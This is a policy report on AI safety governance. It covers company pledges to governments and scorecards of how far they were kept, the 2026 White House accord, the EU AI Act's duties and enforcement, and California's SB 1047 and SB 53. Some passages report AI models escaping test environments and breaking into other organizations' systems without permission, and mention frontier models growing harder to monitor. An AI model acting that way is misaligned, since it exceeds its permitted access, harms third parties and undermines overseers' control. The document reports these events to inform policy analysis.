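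The shortage of assessors may be less severe for AI, because a rule limited to frontier models would cover far fewer companies than the 80,000 that needed CMMC certification. Even a six-figure fee is small compared with the cost of training such a model. But assessors with the right expertise would be hard to find. Extending the rule to every downstream developer would again make the number of assessors a problem, and a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could struggle to pay what a defense contractor pays.

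The largest difference between defense contractors and AI developers is how much leverage the government has over them. The Defense Department can refuse to award a contract until a company is certified, which keeps the department's information off that company's network. The same threat could work on AI developers that want to sell to the government, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and has no federal customers. To make certification binding on such a developer, a government would have to forbid it from uploading the weights until it was certified, which would make certification a release license.

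## Company safety pledges to governments, and how far they were kept

A safety pledge requires less of a developer than certification does. The company makes a public promise to a government, usually alongside its competitors. If it breaks the promise, only its reputation suffers, and only if outsiders find out. Leading AI developers have made three rounds of these promises: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026.

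### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Four of the eight commitments concerned safety and security: internal and external red-teaming of models, sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies, protecting unreleased weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The other four, meant to earn public trust, were to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, report what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

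The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the first signatories promised nothing about the products they were already selling. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Both versions promised to protect only proprietary and unreleased weights, so a company could publish its weights without breaking the pledge.

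The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, but the government never set up a way to monitor them (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, is the most thorough attempt to find out what the signatories did.

### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access them. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. The method follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard of what developers disclose.

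The researchers used documents available by December 31, 2024, and looked mainly at each company's flagship model. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is only fair agreement, since random guessing would have matched about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledge. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy."

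The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed at 80%, then Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst at showing that they secured their model weights, averaging 17%. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats. The companies also scored poorly, at 34%, on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

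Some of the high scores overstate how much the companies did. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

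The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cutoff, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies' existing practices were already closer to what the pledge required. If so, the scores reflect differences between the companies more than any effect of signing. The study has no earlier scores for comparison, and it cannot show what any of these companies would have done without the pledge.

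### Open-weight and closed developers

The company scores from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of open-weight and closed developers, though the researchers did not make one themselves. Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI had all published weights for major models by the end of 2024. Their scores ranged from 37% for Stability AI to 67% for Meta and averaged 50%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which kept their flagship models closed, averaged 80%.

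Openness is probably not the main reason for that gap. Inflection and Apple also kept their main models closed but scored 37% and 13%. Meta scored the same as Amazon. The top scorers were mostly large frontier developers with staff to write safety documents, and the six that belonged to the industry's main safety association took the top six places.

All five open-weight developers scored zero on securing weights, even though they need to protect a model's weights until they release it. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring each company's commitments to its place in the supply chain, since some signatories hardly develop models. The same reasoning would support separate commitments for open-weight developers, such as a promise to test a model with its refusals removed before uploading it.

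### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 made a more demanding promise. According to the British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assesses severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough.

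Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which made the group more international than the White House signatories. Each company still chose its own thresholds, much as NIST's draft on misuse leaves the tolerable level of risk to the developer. But outsiders can judge a company against the thresholds it publishes.

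*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so by that count 60% had published a framework, the easiest part of the promise to check. At least six of the other eight, including Mistral and Zhipu, had released open-weight models. Meta and Nvidia had also released such models and still published frameworks, so open-weight developers are evidently able to write them.

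Checking whether companies obey their safety frameworks is much harder than checking whether the frameworks exist. Outsiders can read a framework's thresholds, but they usually cannot see the test results that would show whether a model crossed one. A company can also revise its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that grades companies on their general safety practices rather than their compliance with any one pledge. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got grades in the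 D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

The five companies with the lowest grades had all published weights for some of their models, while the top three relied mainly on closed ones. As with the White House scores, other explanations are possible. Three of the five are Chinese and may disclose less to an American nonprofit, and a panel's grades depend partly on what its members consider important. Both the index and the White House scores show large differences between companies, so the industry-wide promise has not produced a common standard.

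### What a published document can show

These scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a signatory could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and scored zero on them. Silence about security is sometimes sensible, because details of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. The 17% score for securing weights therefore means that the public had little evidence of whether the companies protected them. Wang and colleagues reply that each of the three indicators was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

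A company could also earn credit while behaving badly, because the researchers counted a documented step even if the company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. By the same rule, Microsoft would not automatically have lost points for releasing WizardLM 2 in 2024 without the required safety test.

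According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face. The hack set off a new round of demands for safety rules. OpenAI's 83% score dates from the end of 2024, so the report does not contradict it. But a scorecard built from a company's own publications would miss a warning that stayed in its internal email.

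For the first anniversary of the White House pledge, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven companies that first signed it, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the replies showed progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The scores show a similar pattern, but the companies' replies have the same weakness as their documents.

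### Lessons from the chemical industry

Self-regulation is easier to evaluate in an industry where someone keeps count of the harms. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care program. Its members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years, the program had no formal penalties for members that ignored the codes.

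King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what would be expected for its size and line of business. This let them test whether members improved faster than chemical companies that stayed out.

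Members of the program improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, some companies will join a program to improve their reputation and leave the effort to others. Emissions were falling across the industry, so anyone who looked only at the members would have seen less pollution after they joined and might have credited the program.

The study was not randomized, and companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Chemical plants also differ from AI developers. But unlike the AI scorecards, the study measured what companies did, which was possible because a law required every factory to report. AI has no comparable public record of dangerous test results, attempted thefts of model weights, or harm from released models, so it would be hard to tell whether a pledge had worked.

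### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed new promises at the White House. The agreement is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

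Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, while Huang helped gather support. The companies therefore largely wrote their own commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text. Both companies had signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul. All six signatories are American, so the accord leaves out every foreign developer of open-weight models.

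The accord calls for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
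2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The language about breaking into systems was a response to recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

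*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The 2023 pledge, for example, included red-teaming by outsiders. The accord goes further by asking for an auditor to examine the company's controls, in addition to tests of its models, and by making a board committee responsible for the results.

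It originally had no timetable. On December 3, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Trump had announced in October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The companies agreed to the dates below, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

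| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may run |
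| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The last item is weaker than the rest because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then takes two years to report.

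A larger gap is that each company decides what its own controls are meant to do. Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether those controls are "operating as intended," according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company that plans only a few simple tests and runs them properly could pass. The defense contractors' assessors at least checked everyone against the same 110 requirements. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which could eventually close this gap.

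The accord also does not say that anyone outside the company will see the audit, which goes to the board committee. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested a public report six months after signing. The new accord, written a year after their paper, has no such requirement. But its dates make it easier to check than the 2023 pledge, because a reporter can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor and who it is.

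The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Duball reports that he also said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," a problem for private auditors as much as for government inspectors. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with wrongdoing, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, which usually acts against companies that deceive the public. The FTC chairman's later role on the task force may give the agency more involvement.

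Existing law can still penalize a company for the harm itself. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the model acted on its own. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and its outcome is uncertain.

Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. King and Lenox's results support the skeptics on sanctions, but Responsible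 Care also lacked mandatory outside audits in the years they studied, so their study cannot show how much audits alone would help.

For open-weight models, the accord would be most useful before release. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed the same text as Anthropic, and its four layers do not distinguish between models offered as a service and models offered for download. Once the weights are public, neither the internal team nor the auditor can monitor how people use them. An audit completed before release could catch weak testing in time, but the accord does not require a company to wait for one.

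The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Duball writes that the accord is a stopgap because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress has been unable to agree on any.

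## The EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still meet these duties, which took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

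### What every provider owes

A provider is a company, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model through a programming interface, a cloud service or a download counts as putting it on the market. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, so the rules also cover models trained with far less computation than the most advanced ones.

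Under *Article 53*, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when rights holders opt out of having their work used
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

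A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties are mostly about disclosure, and none requires a provider to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must do that. These are models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

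### Models with systemic risk

*Article 51* presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it outdated. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

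Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The duty to notify therefore depends on compute, but the Commission can then consider what the model can do. This partly answers the usual objection that compute measures effort rather than danger, although a small, capable model can still go unnoticed until someone draws attention to it.

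Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. The provider must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

| Stage | What the provider of a systemic-risk model must do | What the Commission can do |
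|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold; assess risks from development; secure the model | Request information; accept or reject the argument that the model is an exception |
| Before release in the EU | Test the model, reduce the risks, and prepare the documentation, copyright policy and training summary | In urgent cases, order the provider to keep the model off the market |
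| After release | Report incidents, keep the documentation current and continue to manage risks | Evaluate the model, request fixes, a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |

The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how strong the security must be. The code is meant to fill in such details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. Providers who don't follow the code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by "alternative adequate means." The code is temporary. Once the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a company that meets it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

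### Why this is not a release license

A provider notifies the Commission that a powerful model exists or is coming, but does not need the Commission's approval, or even a reply, to release it. Notification therefore resembles registration, and the Commission's other powers amount to a blocking power.

Before the European Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern." The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there legally binding. Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or ignores a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

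The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026, strengthened the blocking power. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a provider from offering a model, after only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation also lets the Commission's evaluators request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The evaluators can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing.

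For an open-weight model, these powers are most useful before the developer releases the weights, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The two-week notification rule could give officials months of warning, since a developer usually knows before training begins how much compute it has set aside. To act before release, officials would still need evidence of a breach, and most of it would have to come from the developer.

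### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from documenting their models for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on them. According to the European Commission, open-source providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary.

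To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data or code. The copyright license, which matters more, must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider may not charge for it. A standard permissive license such as Apache 2.0 should qualify, but Meta's more restrictive terms for Llama 3.2 probably would not.

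The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. An open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the same duties as a closed one unless the Commission accepts that it is an exception. The exempt models are therefore mostly weaker ones, for which an exemption reduces safety least. But some duties, such as reporting incidents, are much harder to perform when the developer cannot monitor how people use the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges this problem and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

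### When someone else modifies the model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model usually becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For example, suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it under a license that qualifies for the exemption. A German company that fine-tunes the model and publishes the new weights would usually become a provider if the fine-tuning used more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

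| Operations the company adds | Share of the original compute | What the company owes as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.2% | Nothing |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 50% | A copyright policy and training summary for its changes, plus documentation of those changes unless its own release qualifies as open source |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 83% | Notification and the systemic-risk duties, with no open-source exemption |

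In the last case, the original training and the modification add up to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 counts cumulative compute, so the new model crosses the systemic-risk threshold even though the original did not. In all three cases, the original developer must still have a copyright policy and a training summary for its own model. The company may have separate duties under the Act if it sells the assistant for a sensitive use.

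Almost all fine-tuning falls in the first row. The Commission intended this, so that people could build on existing models without taking on a frontier developer's paperwork. The company may struggle to tell which row it is in, because the exemption excuses the original developer from giving it technical documentation. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that if the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, it can use fallback thresholds in the guidelines.

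The rule's weakness is that a dangerous change can take little compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than any of the thresholds, and whoever does it normally has no obligations under these rules. Slaughter and May describe compute as only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in theory pursue someone who removed the safeguards from a powerful model, though it would first have to find that person. In practice, the original developer has to anticipate such changes when it assesses the risks of releasing the weights.

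A different rule applies to developers that update their own models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that later training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The provider only has to keep its documentation and risk assessment current. Any licensing agency would have to decide which updates need a fresh application, but this rule spares the EU that decision.

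### Who signed the code

The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Kroet (2025) reported on August 1 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no explanation for the lower number. xAI objected to the copyright provisions as overreach and had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

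Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The claim about legal uncertainty is hard to assess from outside. On whether the code goes beyond the Act, the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code is supposed to help providers meet existing obligations without adding new ones. A company that thinks a measure goes further than the law can decline to sign and defend its own approach, as Meta now has to.

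Open-weight developers split largely by region over signing the code. In Europe, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Among North American companies that have released open weights, IBM, OpenAI and Cohere signed, but Meta and Nvidia did not. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, did not sign either. Developers may decline to sign, but the Act still applies to any general-purpose model they offer in the EU, including as a download.

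Mistral signed the code, although METR had counted it among the companies without a published safety framework after the Seoul summit. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and it carried little risk for the first year because the AI Office promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### Enforcement since August 2026

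The Commission gained its new powers just after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

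Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients.

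The Commission's public tone soon hardened. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

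OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily handed over some documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission followed up in November by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

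By early December, it had apparently announced no finding that any provider had broken these rules, and no fine.

A legal dispute that only the Court of Justice can settle could limit the outcome of the two cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the companies' testing. But Article 55 explicitly requires providers to address risks from a model's development, and Article 52 can require notification while a model is still in training. Those provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. The companies' argument is strongest for a model they never offered to anyone, and weakest if the model was already on the market or the incident revealed poor security around another model that was.

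### Whether legal backing improves compliance

The exchange with OpenAI and Anthropic shows a clear advantage over a pledge, because the AI Office could follow an unsatisfactory voluntary answer with a formal request, and a company can be fined for a false or incomplete reply. Nobody had the authority to demand more when signatories of the White House's 2023 pledge disclosed too little. Access to models was also voluntary before the Commission could require it. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while officials were still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos. Regnier said then that once the Commission's powers began, it would make sure it got access if needed, according to the IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

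Better information does not by itself make companies' conduct safer. Both companies had signed the whole code a year before they disclosed the break-ins, so signing was evidently not enough to prevent them. The break-ins also happened before the Commission could fine anyone, so they are a poor test of the law once it is enforced. No one has done an equivalent of the Responsible Care study for the code.

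The list of signatories is weaker evidence. Meta and Nvidia signed all three rounds of pledges that carried no legal penalties but did not sign the European code, which is what one would expect if companies thought the code would be more burdensome. The code may therefore attract the developers who already find it easiest to follow, in which case high compliance among them would be little evidence of its effect.

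Critics can fairly object that AI companies helped write the standard by which the Commission judges them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The companies therefore had less control over the code than over the 2026 accord. The Commission and a board of member states also had to approve the code. The Commission can still fine signatories for breaking the Act, but it must consider their commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

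Industry influence is harder to avoid in the Act itself. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art," and the leading developers largely determine that standard for frontier models. If they all do a poor job of testing for some danger, a regulator will struggle to show that any one of them fell short. Outside evaluators with access to the models could set a higher standard, which is a good reason for the Commission to use the access it now has.

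Uuk reports that in November 2026 a group of civil-society organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team, or about one compliance officer for each company that received a questionnaire in August. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees if the EU's 2027 budget funds them.

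## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the disclosure law SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier models, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and makes the largest ones follow what they publish. It took effect in January 2026.

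| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

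### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before it began training a model, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for "critical harm," what it would do about the results, and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state attorney general.

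Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable such harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. SB 1047 did not create a release license, because the developer would not have needed an official's approval. The developer would have applied the standard itself, and the attorney general could have sued if it applied the standard incorrectly.

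Each year, an independent auditor would have checked whether the company was following the law, and a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The audit would have provided the outside check that defense contractors' self-assessments lacked. Fines would have grown with the size of the model. At the percentages given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation.

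### Why open-weight developers objected

Open-weight developers objected that the shutdown rule was impractical. Early versions of the bill defined a full shutdown to include copies and derivative models, and critics read this as covering copies on other people's computers, which no developer can switch off. The legislature responded by limiting the rule to training and to copies the developer controlled, so a developer that released its weights would not have had to be able to shut down other people's copies.

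Derivative models were harder to deal with. Open-weight developers said they could not guarantee the safety of every version that someone else might make. The amended bill shifted responsibility to anyone whose spending on changing a model reached a threshold, which Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives as $10 million. Other late amendments replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, and removed the threat of perjury charges over compliance statements.

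The $10 million threshold would have protected the original developer from responsibility for expensive changes. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the developer would still have had to take reasonable care over versions altered that way. In practice, it would have needed to test the model with its refusals removed and keep the weights private if that version was too dangerous.

An open-weight developer could therefore have complied with the final bill, but for a sufficiently dangerous model, complying might have meant not publishing the weights. Whether that was a flaw depends on how one weighs the benefits of open release against the harm from a model that nobody can withdraw. The bill made some allowance for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could already get elsewhere. But information from another model covered by the bill did not count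 as available elsewhere, so a developer could not cite a rival's equally dangerous release as a defense.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security," when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He did not cite open weights as a reason for the veto.

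The first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold. But SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it covers small, dangerous models no better. The stronger case for SB 53 is that a mistaken threshold does less damage. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold could have faced a yearly audit and legal uncertainty over its release under SB 1047, while SB 53 mostly requires paperwork.

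### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

SB 53 places some duties on all frontier developers and more on large ones. According to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" is one whose annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk in their transparency reports and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A separate law, AB 2013, covers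 training data.

The main document is the safety framework, which only large developers have to publish. It explains how the company decides that a risk is serious, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased weights and who is responsible. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As a California State Assembly committee analysis notes, the law sets no particular standards for the practices in the framework. Companies choose their own, much as they did under the Seoul commitments, but SB 53 requires them to follow the standards they choose.

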